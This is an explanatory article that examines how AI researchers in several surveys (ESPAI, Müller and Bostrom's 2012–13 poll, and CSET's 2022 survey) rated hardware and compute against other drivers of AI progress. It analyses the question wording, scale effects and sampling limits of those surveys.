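# How AI researchers in surveys rated hardware and compute as drivers of progress

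## The inputs to AI progress and the claim that experts neglected compute

Artificial intelligence has advanced quickly since 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet turned the field towards deep learning, a family of methods that use a great deal of computation. People in the field disagree about how much of the advance came from computing power and how much from better methods, more data, more money or more researchers. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers on this question. The largest of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators have run since 2016. Researchers' answers are relevant to the claim that experts underestimated the importance of computing power and so expected AI's achievements later than they came.

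AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) divided the sources of progress into five inputs. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the same five when they surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023:

- Hardware cost: the price of a given amount of computation.
- Funding: the budgets of academic and industrial laboratories.
- Data: the size, quality and availability of training datasets, and the work that goes into them.
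- Algorithms: the methods by which systems learn, including new conceptual insights.
- Researcher effort: how many people of a given quality work on AI.

These inputs overlap. Money buys hardware, datasets and researchers' time. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, described several links between hardware and algorithms. Faster chips let an existing algorithm train a larger network on more data. Software that splits work across many chips makes a bigger cluster useful. Faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, so they find better algorithms sooner. If a team discovers a good design by trying thousands of them on cheap chips, one survey respondent may credit algorithms and another hardware without either being wrong.

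### Cheaper hardware and more compute

Training compute does not appear among the five. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is the product of two other quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = spending (dollars) × hardware price-performance (FLOP per dollar)

Hardware price-performance is the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending here means the money used for one model's computation, whereas "funding" also pays salaries and supports thousands of smaller projects.

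Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, estimated the cost of training OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They calculated that one petaFLOPS-day, or roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, cost about $450 at the advertised top speed and cloud price of a Google AI chip. GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, which put the total at about $1.65 million. Chips do not work at full speed throughout a real training run, so Lohn and Musser thought the actual cost was probably closer to $4.6 million.

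A hypothetical laboratory that spends $1 million on a model when a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP gets 10²³ FLOP. If a dollar buys four times as much some years later and the laboratory spends $64 million, its new model gets 2.56 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 256 times as much. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 4 and the larger budget for a factor of 64. A question about the price of hardware therefore concerns only one of the two factors, and in this example the smaller one.

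### Doublings and effective compute

Quantities that grow by multiplication are hard to compare on an ordinary scale because the last step dwarfs all the earlier ones. Researchers therefore count doublings, or plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance. Counting doublings also turns the product above into a sum. The laboratory's 64-fold rise in spending is six doublings and its fourfold gain in price-performance is two, so its compute has doubled eight times. By this measure, hardware supplied a quarter of the growth in compute, a share that makes little sense when the factors are multiplied instead of added.

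Some empirical evidence also supports thinking in ratios. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with an economic production function in which the elasticity of output to computing resources is 0.2. With the other inputs fixed, doubling those resources is associated with about 15% more output, whatever the starting level.

The choice of scale can change an answer substantially. The ESPAI hardware item describes a 20-fold fall in the cost of computing and asks respondents to imagine a fivefold fall instead. In the imagined world, a dollar buys 75% less computing, but the gain is about 46% smaller when measured in doublings.

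Actual spending has grown much faster than price-performance. According to Lohn and Musser, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as the 2012 model that popularised deep learning, a little over 19 doublings in eight years. They cite a doubling time of three to five years for compute per dollar over roughly the same decade. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* gives nearly the same pace, with the cheapest hardware prices falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. At that pace, compute per dollar doubles two or three times at most in eight years, so spending has to account for most of the other 17 or so doublings. This estimate slightly overstates the role of spending, because chipmakers also gained speed by letting chips calculate with less precise numbers. Lohn and Musser say this made Nvidia's newest processors two to three times faster at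 training than those of 2017, while full-precision operations per dollar had hardly changed. Including this gain adds about one doubling to the contribution from hardware.

Algorithmic progress here means improvements in method that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used the term in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. In its example, a model has twice the compute of its predecessor and algorithms that need half as much compute for the same result, so effective compute has risen fourfold. METR's full definition of the increase is how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using algorithms from the earlier model's time, given about three months to adapt them to the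 larger scale.

The hard part of measuring algorithmic progress is deciding when two models perform equally well, and every estimate depends on that decision. Earlier work often compared how accurately models predict text, but this measure misses gains from later stages of training, such as those behind reasoning models. METR resorted to considering how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge economic value.

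If the invented laboratory's algorithms also became 16 times more efficient, its full account would look like this:

| Factor | Growth | Doublings | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 64-fold | 6 | 50% |
| Hardware price-performance | 4-fold | 2 | 17% |
| Training compute (spending × price-performance) | 256-fold | 8 | 67% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 16-fold | 4 | 33% |
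| Effective compute | 4,096-fold | 12 | 100% |

Suppose a researcher knows all this and believes that progress tracks the doublings of effective compute. If asked how much progress would have been lost had hardware improved half as far on a log scale, with budgets unchanged, this researcher should answer one doubling in twelve, or about 8%. That answer would look like a very low opinion of compute, even though the researcher credits compute with two thirds of the progress. Budgets might also have changed, because more expensive hardware could have discouraged laboratories from large training runs or made them spend more on the same runs. The right answer therefore depends on how laboratories would have reacted, which the question doesn't specify.

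### The claim in two parts

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, made an early and influential version of the claim that experts neglected compute. He wrote that most AI research had been conducted as if the available computation were constant. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that used more computation beat systems that researchers had built around human knowledge. His evidence is what researchers built, which may differ from what they would have said in a survey. He also noted that the extra computation arrives over a slightly longer time than a typical research project lasts. Researchers may therefore sensibly treat hardware as fixed during a project without holding any false belief about compute. Sutton argued from the falling cost of computation and did not mention the growth in budgets that supplied most of the doublings after 2012.

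In the form under test here, the claim has two parts. AI researchers gave compute too little weight as a driver of progress, and this made their forecasts of milestones too late. (A milestone is a defined achievement, such as beating the best human players at a certain game, whose date people can forecast and later check.)

Showing that experts underweighted compute requires comparing the weight they gave it with a measured weight for the same input over the same period. A rating of hardware prices cannot stand in for a rating of total compute, as the invented laboratory shows. The error also has to run in one direction. If some respondents put compute far too high and others far too low, the field is uncertain, which is a different problem from underweighting. Without an outside measurement, the same answers can support opposite conclusions. In 2024, Grace, Stewart and colleagues took their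 respondents' fairly even ratings of the five inputs as evidence against "a common narrative" that cheap computing dominates AI progress. Anyone who already accepts that narrative will take the even ratings as evidence that the respondents were mistaken. The peer-reviewed version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in October 2025, omits the sentence about this narrative from the corresponding passage.

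The claim that neglecting compute made forecasts too late assumes that the forecasts were too late, which is disputed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the experts' overall view of the pace "just right". More recently, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks, with one clear underestimate, of 20 percentage points, on the cybersecurity test Cybench.

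Where forecasts did come out late, someone still has to connect the lateness to the weight on compute. The obvious test is whether people who gave compute more weight also forecast better. Even that comparison can mislead, because a forecast that starts from compute needs two separate judgements:

years until a milestone = doublings of effective compute still needed ÷ doublings per year

If a milestone requires 12 more doublings of compute, a forecaster who expects two doublings a year will predict it in six years, and one who expects one doubling a year will predict it in twelve. Both may agree entirely that compute drives progress.

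A late forecast is weak evidence that its author thought compute unimportant. Lohn and Musser credited compute with much of the previous decade's progress and still forecast a slowdown. They took a trend in which the compute of the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, and calculated that by 2026 a single model on that trend would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States. They concluded that the growth had to break within two or three years. By contrast, respondents to an earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), gave an aggregate probability above 75% that the same trend would last ten years. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2025 review by John Crox found that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had both underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, even though their models estimate when advanced AI will arrive from the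 compute it would need.

### What "important" can mean

Researchers who call compute important, or unimportant, may have any of four things in mind.

One kind of rating is an estimate of an input's past contribution. *AI Progress = Leaderboards + Compute + Data + Algorithms* quotes Michael Witbrock, a research manager at IBM, as estimating that about two thirds of the previous ten years' advances came from processing power, 20% from bigger datasets and 10% from better algorithms. His figures are shares of a whole, whereas the ESPAI answers are estimates of the loss from having less of one input, and these can add up to more than 100% because the inputs overlap. Historical measurements can most directly contradict ratings of past contribution.

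Hardware's importance to future progress may differ from its importance to past progress. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups about human-level AI and the research approaches that might lead to it. In the results on the website of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 37.3% of respondents chose faster computing hardware and 47.9% chose cognitive science. A respondent could believe that hardware had contributed most to progress so far but that the remaining obstacles lay elsewhere, and measurements of past progress would not refute that view.

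Some respondents may be thinking of the limits on their own work. Lohn and Musser point out that most AI projects are far smaller than the record-setting ones. A researcher whose project waits on labelled medical images can truthfully say that more chips would not help, even though the best-known systems advance mainly through larger training runs. Who answers a survey therefore matters. When Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, people in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. This could tilt the ratings either way, because academics with few chips may feel the shortage strongly or may have picked problems that need little computation.

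The last possibility is a judgement about whether scaling is enough to reach human-level AI. Scaling means improving systems with more compute, larger models and more data while keeping broadly the same methods. People can doubt that it will be enough and still rank compute above every other input. Sutton comes close to this position. He held that making use of computation is the only thing that matters in the long run, but that this requires methods that can use more of it, above all search and learning. He also wanted researchers to keep looking for general methods that let machines make their own discoveries. If a survey offered him only a choice between "scaling is enough" and "new ideas are needed", he could choose the second without having neglected compute.

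## Surveys asking how much progress would have been lost with half of each input

In its surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine that AI research had received less of one input and to estimate how much less progress there would have been. This counterfactual question avoided the word "important", and its answers are percentages of progress lost. A median of 50% for hardware means that at least half of the respondents thought slower improvement in hardware would have reduced progress by half or more.

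### The respondents

In 2016, AI Impacts asked each participant in this part of the survey to rate three of the five inputs, chosen at random. Between 59 and 71 people rated each input. The 333 ratings imply about 111 participants, of whom only about 33 would have rated both hardware and algorithms. Comparing the 2016 ratings of those two inputs therefore mostly means comparing answers from different people.

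For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses (17%). Far fewer people rated the inputs, because each person probably saw only one of the three blocks labelled "4 of 7", which covered inputs, progress in the respondent's own area, and disagreements among researchers. An equal split would have sent about 250 people to the question on inputs, or closer to 180 if everyone who abandoned the survey did so before reaching it.

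In 2023, Grace and colleagues invited authors from six venues instead of two. They offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part, while an analysis of 199 earlier surveys would predict about 10% for such a long mailing list. Again, only a random part of the sample received the question on inputs. People who saw a question rarely skipped it, so any bias comes mostly from who agreed to take the survey. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention hardware, so strong views on compute are unlikely to have drawn many people in.

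### The wording

Respondents to the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts published in full, saw the five changes below, with one or two example answers under each.

| Input | Imagined change | Size of the cut | Example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000 | 2-fold | 50 and 20 |
| Hardware cost | Costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 4-fold | 75 and 20 |
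| Data | Half as much effort on the size and availability of training datasets | 2-fold | 20 |
| Funding | An average laboratory budget of $10 million a year instead of $20 million | 2-fold | 20 |
| Algorithms | Half as much algorithmic progress, for instance insights half as frequent | Depends on the measure of progress | 20 |

Every item ended with the same question: "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" AI Impacts said at the top of the block that progress in capabilities is an imprecise concept, and told respondents to use whatever conception of it came naturally.

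The way respondents measure progress affects their answers. A researcher might believe that slower hardware would have left AI in 2022 where it actually stood in 2018. If she measures progress since 2012 in years, the field would have lost four years out of ten, so she answers 40%. If she measures it by advances and thinks two thirds of them came after 2018, she answers 67%. Her belief about hardware is the same in both cases, so some of the disagreement among respondents may be about how to measure progress rather than what caused it.

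The period is also unclear for hardware. In 2016 respondents read that computing costs had fallen 20-fold over the last ten years. By 2022 AI Impacts had changed "ten" to "n", and Grace and colleagues kept the "n" in 2023. The other four items concern "the past decade". At the rate AI Impacts estimated separately, a tenfold fall in hardware prices every 10 to 16 years, a 20-fold fall takes 13 to 21 years. A careful respondent in 2022 would have judged hardware over a longer period than the other four inputs, including years before deep learning took off. Most people probably skipped this calculation and thought about recent years for every input, but the wording allows either approach.

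### The answers

| Input | Raters, 2016 | Median loss, 2016 | Median loss, 2022 | Effect in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | 64 | 50% | 60% | Greatest |
| Algorithms | 59 | 50% | 50% | One of the two smallest |
| Data | 71 | 40% | 50% | In between |
| Funding | 68 | 40% | 35% | In between |
| Researcher effort | 71 | 30% | 25% | One of the two smallest |

Hardware ranked first in all three years, tied with algorithms in 2016. The medians add up to 210% in 2016 and 220% in 2022 because the inputs overlap.

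Grace and colleagues published the 2023 answers as a box plot, which shows the mean, the median and the middle half of the answers for each input but doesn't give their values. They described the results for the five inputs as relatively even and the range of views about each input as wide. AI Impacts also showed the spread of the 2016 answers only in charts, and for 2022 it reported only medians.

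Between 2016 and 2022, the medians for hardware and data each rose by ten points, while those for funding and researcher effort fell by five. This may reflect the different decades that respondents were considering. Those surveyed in 2016 were looking back to 2006, and about half of that period came before the breakthrough of deep learning, whereas models and datasets grew enormously over the ten years before the 2022 survey.

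The change could also be noise. With 64 answers ranked by size, the usual 95% interval for the median runs from about the 25th to about the 40th. When answers vary this much, that range could easily cover ten points. The change in wording from "10 years" to "n years" is another possible cause. AI Impacts invited everyone who had completed the 2016 survey back in 2022 and gave them the same questions, so comparing the answers of people who responded both times would show whether they had changed their minds.

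Algorithms, by contrast, fell from a tie for first place in 2016 to the bottom two in 2023. If opinion really changed, researchers came to give less weight to the input that is most their own work. However, the 2023 sample also included authors from AAAI and IJCAI, general AI conferences whose members work on a wider range of subjects. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the added venues held views similar to those of NeurIPS and ICML authors, but their published comparison covers milestone forecasts. Groups that agree on those forecasts may still disagree about what drove progress. The five results were also close together, so a small shift in any of them could change the order.

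### A fourfold cut for hardware

Respondents were asked to imagine half as many researchers, half as much work on data or half the funding, each a reduction by a factor of two. In the hardware question, a dollar buys 5 times as much computing at the end of the period as at the start, instead of 20 times as much, which is a reduction by a factor of four. AI Impacts accurately described the cost of computing as falling "around half as far on a log scale", since a 20-fold fall is 4.3 doublings of computing per dollar and a fivefold fall is 2.3. But the hardware change is still the largest of those with a definite size. Grace and colleagues noted that hardware was an exception and said they had kept the question that way to match the previous surveys.

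A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose a respondent believes that equal proportional cuts in computing per dollar always remove equal proportions of progress:

share of progress remaining = (share of computing per dollar remaining)^e

The exponent e measures how strongly progress depends on computing per dollar. In 2022 the median loss was 60%, so 40% of the progress would have remained with a quarter of the computing per dollar. Solving 0.40 = 0.25^e gives an e of about 0.66. With half the computing per dollar, 0.5^0.66, or 63%, of the progress would remain, a loss of 37% instead of 60%.

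Another respondent may assume that each lost doubling reduces progress by the same number of percentage points. The fourfold cut removes two doublings and a twofold cut removes one, so the loss halves from 60% to 30%. The table applies both rules to the 2016 and 2022 medians and compares the results with the unchanged answers for the other inputs.

| Hardware median | 2016 | Place among the five | 2022 | Place among the five |
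|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given, for a fourfold cut | 50% | Joint 1st | 60% | 1st |
| For a twofold cut, equal proportions lost | 29% | 5th | 37% | 3rd |
| For a twofold cut, equal points per doubling | 25% | 5th | 30% | 4th |

Hardware no longer ranks first under either rule. In 2016 it also ranks below researcher effort, though by only one point under the first rule.

The correction probably goes too far, because AI would have half as many researchers for the whole decade, while the hardware shortage would grow gradually. Hardware prices start at the same level in the real and imagined worlds. If they fall at steady rates, computing in the imagined world is twice as expensive as it really was by the midpoint and four times as expensive only at the end. Averaged over the whole period on a log scale, the hardware shortage is exactly twofold, the same as for researchers.

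Whether the average price gap or the gap at the end matters more depends on how one thinks progress happens. The largest models of the final year would face the full fourfold price, while the earlier experiments that researchers learned from would face a smaller increase. Respondents may have been thinking mainly of the later years, when the gap would be widest. In 2023, 60% of them said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and 17% said the first half.

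The size of the cut especially distorts the comparison with funding. A laboratory that spent its entire budget on computing would get half the compute if its funding were halved, but only a quarter if hardware cost four times as much. A respondent who cared only about the quantity of compute would therefore rate the hardware change as worse. Real laboratories also pay salaries and buy data, which should raise the loss from halved funding. Even so, the difference in compute may explain part of the gap in 2022, when the medians were 60% for hardware and 35% for funding.

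Hardware and algorithms are easier to compare, since both items remove about half of an improvement. If algorithms had become 16 times more efficient, halving that gain on a log scale would leave a fourfold improvement, the same reduction as for hardware. Respondents who followed the suggestion to imagine half as many insights may have pictured a different reduction. Hardware and algorithms were level in 2016, and hardware was ten points higher in 2022.

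The order of the inputs is thus not robust enough to show that researchers put cheap computing above everything else. It also gives little support to the view that they consider hardware unimportant. Even after the harsher correction, the median respondent in 2022 estimated that doubling the price of computing would have reduced progress by 30%.

### The printed examples

Under the hardware item, respondents read that they should write 75 if they believed progress was linear in computing per dollar. No other input came with such a high example. The 75 could have raised the answers for hardware through anchoring, the tendency of people to give estimates close to a number they have just seen.

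The medians for the other inputs do not fit a simple version of this explanation. The question about researcher effort gave 50 and 20 as examples, while the questions about data and algorithms gave only 20. If the examples had determined the answers, researcher effort should have scored higher than data and algorithms. It scored lower in both years with available numbers. In 2022, its median was 25%, compared with 50% each for data and algorithms. AI Impacts also used the same examples in 2016 and 2022, so they cannot explain why the hardware median rose between those years.

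The examples could plausibly still have had a smaller influence. The example of 75 came with the reasoning that progress might be proportional to the computing that a dollar buys. A respondent who thought in doublings should have written about 46, but no example showed that reasoning. The medians of 50% and 60% lie between 46 and 75, nearer to 46. Perhaps most people thought roughly in doublings and the 75 led some of them to answer higher. The example of 20, which appeared under all five items, may also have drawn the answers for different inputs closer together.

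Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study of existential risk as an extreme example of how much such details can matter. Ezra Karger and his co-authors asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. The answers differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates had seen example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers' forecasts in ESPAI also depend heavily on wording, though researchers are used to numbers and may be harder to sway. In 2023, the aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) was 17 years away when people were asked to name the year, and 34 years away when they were asked for probabilities by fixed years.

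Grace and colleagues measured the effect of wording on the forecasts by giving two random groups different wordings. They used only one wording for the inputs, so the size of any such effect there is unknown. A survey could easily measure it by giving half of the respondents no examples and asking the other half to imagine that hardware costs had fallen 10-fold instead of 20-fold, a twofold cut like those for the other inputs.

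### Answers of 0% and 100%

For every input, Grace and colleagues received many more answers of exactly 0% and 100% than they expected, and they suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the question. Taken literally, an answer of 100% for hardware means that AI would have made no progress if computing had become only five times cheaper, which is very hard to defend because the field has produced some results in every decade. An answer of 0% is easier to defend, since a respondent might think that laboratories would have spent more to make up for expensive hardware, or that half of all researchers were duplicating the work of the other half.

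A respondent could misread the question and enter the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost, so that 100 meant no loss. Another could rate how necessary the input is, and write 100 because AI cannot run without computers. In 2022 AI Impacts invited respondents to comment on how they had interpreted this group of questions. The comments of people who wrote 0 or 100 would be the best evidence of what they meant.

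Some mistakes in the forecasting questions are detectable because the answers are inconsistent, as when someone rates a milestone less likely to have happened by 2043 than by 2033. Grace and colleagues removed such answers, which came from 206 of the 2,752 people whose forecasts they checked, or about 7%. An item on inputs asks for a single number from 0 to 100, so this kind of check can't catch misreadings. They excluded no answers to the inputs question in 2023, so any misreadings are still in the results.

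Mistaken answers of 0 or 100 may not change the medians much. If 15 people out of 100 wrote 0 by mistake and 5 wrote 100 by mistake, removing all 20 answers would move the median about five places up the ordered list, which in most sets of answers is a difference of a few points. Such mistakes affect means more. Reversed answers in the middle of the scale are a worse problem, since nobody can tell an 80 that means "lost" from an 80 that means "left".

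Misreadings also make the inputs look more alike than respondents think they are. If a fifth of respondents give answers unrelated to the input they are asked about, the differences between the means shrink by a fifth, so a real gap of 30 points appears as 24.

### The missing researchers

The shortage of respondents from industry could matter more for this question than for most, because companies train the largest models. Grace and colleagues estimated the shortage by using public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. They looked at gender, region, seniority, citations and workplace, and found the largest gap for industry.

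The underrepresentation of industry among respondents probably had little effect on the overall answers. Suppose that people in industry made up 30% of the non-respondents. With the reported ratio of 61%, they would be about 18% of the respondents and 28% of everyone contacted. If their answers for hardware averaged 20 points higher than those of academics, weighting them by their share of everyone contacted would raise the overall mean by about 2 points. Nothing suggests that the difference was that large. Academics and industry researchers gave the same median, 5%, for the chance of human extinction from AI, although that question has little to do with compute.

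More people were missing from the survey because they were never invited than because they declined. Everyone on the 2023 invitation list had published at one of the six venues in the previous year. This excluded engineers who build computing clusters and company researchers who train large models, unless they had also published such a paper. These people know best what a large increase in compute achieves. Highly cited authors were also underrepresented, since those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

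Many respondents also had too little experience to judge a whole decade firsthand. The median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest. Someone who joined the field in 2018 has seen large models overtake older methods, but has to rely on papers and colleagues to know what the field could do with the hardware of 2013.

### Even answers and the dominant driver

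When Grace and colleagues turned their preprint into a journal article, they moved the section on the causes of progress from the main results to an appendix. They cut the remark about cheap computing as the dominant driver and the observation that researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest effects. They moved the explanation of the different hardware wording from a footnote to the appendix's main text and the chart caption. They kept the statement that hardware had the greatest effect, as well as the comments on the wide range of views and the suspected misunderstandings.

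Moving the result to the appendices is not necessarily a retraction, since other results went there too, such as the occupations that respondents expected machines to take over last. Still, the shorter account is easier to defend, because similar answers for each input are poor evidence against one input being the main driver of progress.

Similar averages across inputs can hide opposite opinions. If half of the respondents wrote 90 for hardware and 10 for algorithms, and the other half did the reverse, both means would be 50 even though every respondent thought one input mattered much more than the other. The answers vary widely enough to make something like this possible, but the averages alone cannot confirm it. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised responses, so anyone can check how often the same person gave one input a much higher rating than the rest.

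A second difficulty would remain even if every respondent gave the same five answers. How strongly an input drives progress depends on both how sensitive progress is to it and how much the input has grown. Halving the number of researchers, the work on data or the funding tests only sensitivity. Suppose that halving either the number of researchers or the amount of training compute would have reduced progress by 30%. If the number of researchers doubled once over the decade while training compute doubled six times (a 64-fold increase), compute contributed six times as much to the growth, measured in doublings, even though the two survey answers are identical.

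The hardware item accounts for growth by having respondents imagine a smaller fall in prices, but it leaves out the growth in budgets. The funding item halves those budgets rather than their growth. A researcher convinced that compute had driven most of the progress could therefore have given five nearly equal answers without contradicting herself.

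## Surveys asking researchers to pick the most important factor

Making researchers name the most important driver of progress would remove some of this ambiguity. Two surveys came close to doing this, but neither required a single choice. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's poll, run in 2012 and 2013, let respondents tick as many options as they liked. A 2022 survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had respondents rate five factors one at a time. The results show how many people thought an input was important, but not how many would have put it first.

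### Routes to human-level AI in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report 170 replies from 549 people in four groups.

| Group | Members | Invited | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) |
| AGI | Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) |
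| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 26 (10%) |
| TOP100 | The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 100 | 29 (29%) |

Müller and Bostrom counted a reply twice if the respondent belonged to two groups, so slightly fewer than 170 people may have answered. The AGI group supplied 42% of the replies, and the most-cited authors supplied only 17%. Members of the AGI group wanted AI research to return to the goal of general intelligence, while most of the field was working on narrower problems.

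Respondents read that HLMI meant a system able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a lower bar than in ESPAI. They then ticked the research approaches that "might contribute the most" to it, so the question was about future progress. The list had 17 options, and these were the ten most popular:

| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
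| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms discovered through brain research | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary algorithms | 29.0% |

The shares for all 17 options add up to more than 470%, so the average respondent ticked between four and five approaches as contributing "the most". Hardware came fifth, ticked by about 63 people, compared with 81 for cognitive science, 67 for neural networks and 60 for datasets. A few different answers could have changed the order of neural networks, hardware and datasets.

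The list also makes hardware hard to compare with ideas. Fourteen of the options are methods or fields of research, and only hardware and datasets are resources. People who expected new ideas to matter most could easily have split their ticks between logic-based systems, swarm intelligence and the rest, while those who expected computing power to matter most had only one box to tick. At least 47.9% of people must have ticked at least one method, and the actual share is probably much higher. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers online, so anyone can count it. They described the options as an eclectic mix and "not of much significance".

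Some respondents also seem to have read the options in unexpected ways. About 30 ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 7 said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. Perhaps some of the 30 meant that no single method would be enough.

Müller and Bostrom found only one significant difference between the groups. None of the most-cited authors ticked whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain in software, but 46% of the AGI group did. They reported no significant difference on hardware, although the groups were too small to rule one out. With 72 replies from the AGI group and 29 from the most-cited authors, an ordinary statistical test would detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more.

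They asked this question before the one on dates partly to see whether people who favoured a certain approach expected HLMI sooner or later than others did. They found no relevant correlation, so people who ticked hardware did not give noticeably different dates. This is mild evidence against a strong link between the weight people put on hardware and their forecasts, though a yes-or-no tick is a coarse measure of that weight.

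The poll began in November 2012, weeks after AlexNet's success, when few respondents could have known how much computation the next decade's models would use. Neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware together turned out to be behind much of what followed. A respectable number of respondents chose each of these, but fewer than chose any of the three options drawn from the study of minds and brains.

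### Five drivers of progress, rated one by one

CSET ran its survey in June and July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024, *Resource Democratization*) collected the email addresses of 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in any of 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. To reach more of industry, they added 3,894 addresses of people whose LinkedIn profiles listed a job as a machine-learning engineer or a technical role at one of 46 AI start-ups. This second list included some engineers who don't publish, a group ESPAI left out.

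The survey's two main publications give different numbers of respondents. In the summary of its 2023 report, CSET wrote of "more than four hundred" researchers, while Gelles and colleagues wrote of more than 500 in their paper. The numbers differ because 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered only part of it, for a total of 533. CSET's researchers also obtained 47 replies by circulating the questionnaire through their networks. They left these out of the published analysis and found that including them would not have changed any core result.

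If CSET wrote to every address on its lists, 1.7% of people replied and 1.3% finished the survey. ESPAI's response rate a year later was 15%. In CSET's webinar on the survey, Micah Musser, the report's lead author, said critics had raised the low rate several times. He answered that the rate looks worse than it was because many of the addresses were out of date, and that the number of replies matters much more than the rate.

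The point about old addresses is fair, since someone who never saw the invitation did not decline it. The point about the number of replies is weaker. More replies reduce random error, which here is about four or five percentage points either way, but not bias. Suppose heavy users of compute make up 20% of the field and are twice as likely as others to answer a survey. They will be a third of the respondents whether 500 people reply or 50,000. Nobody knows whether CSET's sample has too many heavy users of compute or too few.

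Of those who finished, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government. They said how strongly they agreed that AI progress over the past decade was the result of each of five factors, and then did the same for the next decade. Gelles and colleagues published the share who strongly agreed:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 |
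| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 |
| Stronger support for AI projects | 33% | 42% | +9 |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% | +3 |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 |

*AI innovation race*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, wrongly describes the survey's respondents as choosing the most important of the five factors. It reports that 59% named compute as the primary driver of past progress and 40% expected it to be the main driver in future. The percentages are correct, but respondents could strongly agree with more than one factor. The shares for the past decade add up to 202%, which would be impossible if each person had chosen only one. On average, each respondent strongly agreed with about two of the five.

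The share who would have named compute as the main driver could be higher or lower than 59%. Someone who strongly agreed about both compute and data might have put data first, and someone who only agreed about all five factors might have put compute first.

The answers about the past are hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers overlooked compute. Compute led data by 12 points, which is more than chance would easily produce in a sample of this size, and it led algorithms by 28. CSET's question about "more compute" was broader than ESPAI's, which covered only the price of compute. However, the answers can't be checked against a measured share of progress, because someone who thinks compute supplied 40% of it and someone who thinks it supplied 90% might both strongly agree.

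When researchers were asked about the next decade, algorithms rose from last place to first and compute fell to fourth. The published table puts compute five points above "more researchers", although Musser said in the webinar that compute had come last. The order below algorithms means little, because the other four factors lie within nine points of each other. Gelles and colleagues marked only the changes for compute and algorithms as statistically significant.

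Respondents expected the source of progress to shift. Strong agreement rose for three of the five factors, and the five shares together rose from 202% to 214%. People are usually less certain about the future than the past, which could by itself turn some strong agreement into plain agreement, but it wouldn't explain these increases. Most of those who moved away from strong agreement about compute may still have thought it would help.

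### What limited the respondents' own projects

AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), an interview with Gelles and Kinoshita, describes the survey as an attempt to learn from researchers what resources they lack when they decide what to work on. Much of the questionnaire was therefore about the respondents' own projects, and in those answers they gave compute less importance.

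CSET asked each person about the project of the past five years that had contributed most to their field. 90% said that "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data". Differences in wording probably explain some of the 38-point gap between talent and compute. Almost any research project needs specialised knowledge, but a project can depend heavily on computing without needing a large amount of it. Similarly, a project can depend heavily on data that other groups also have.

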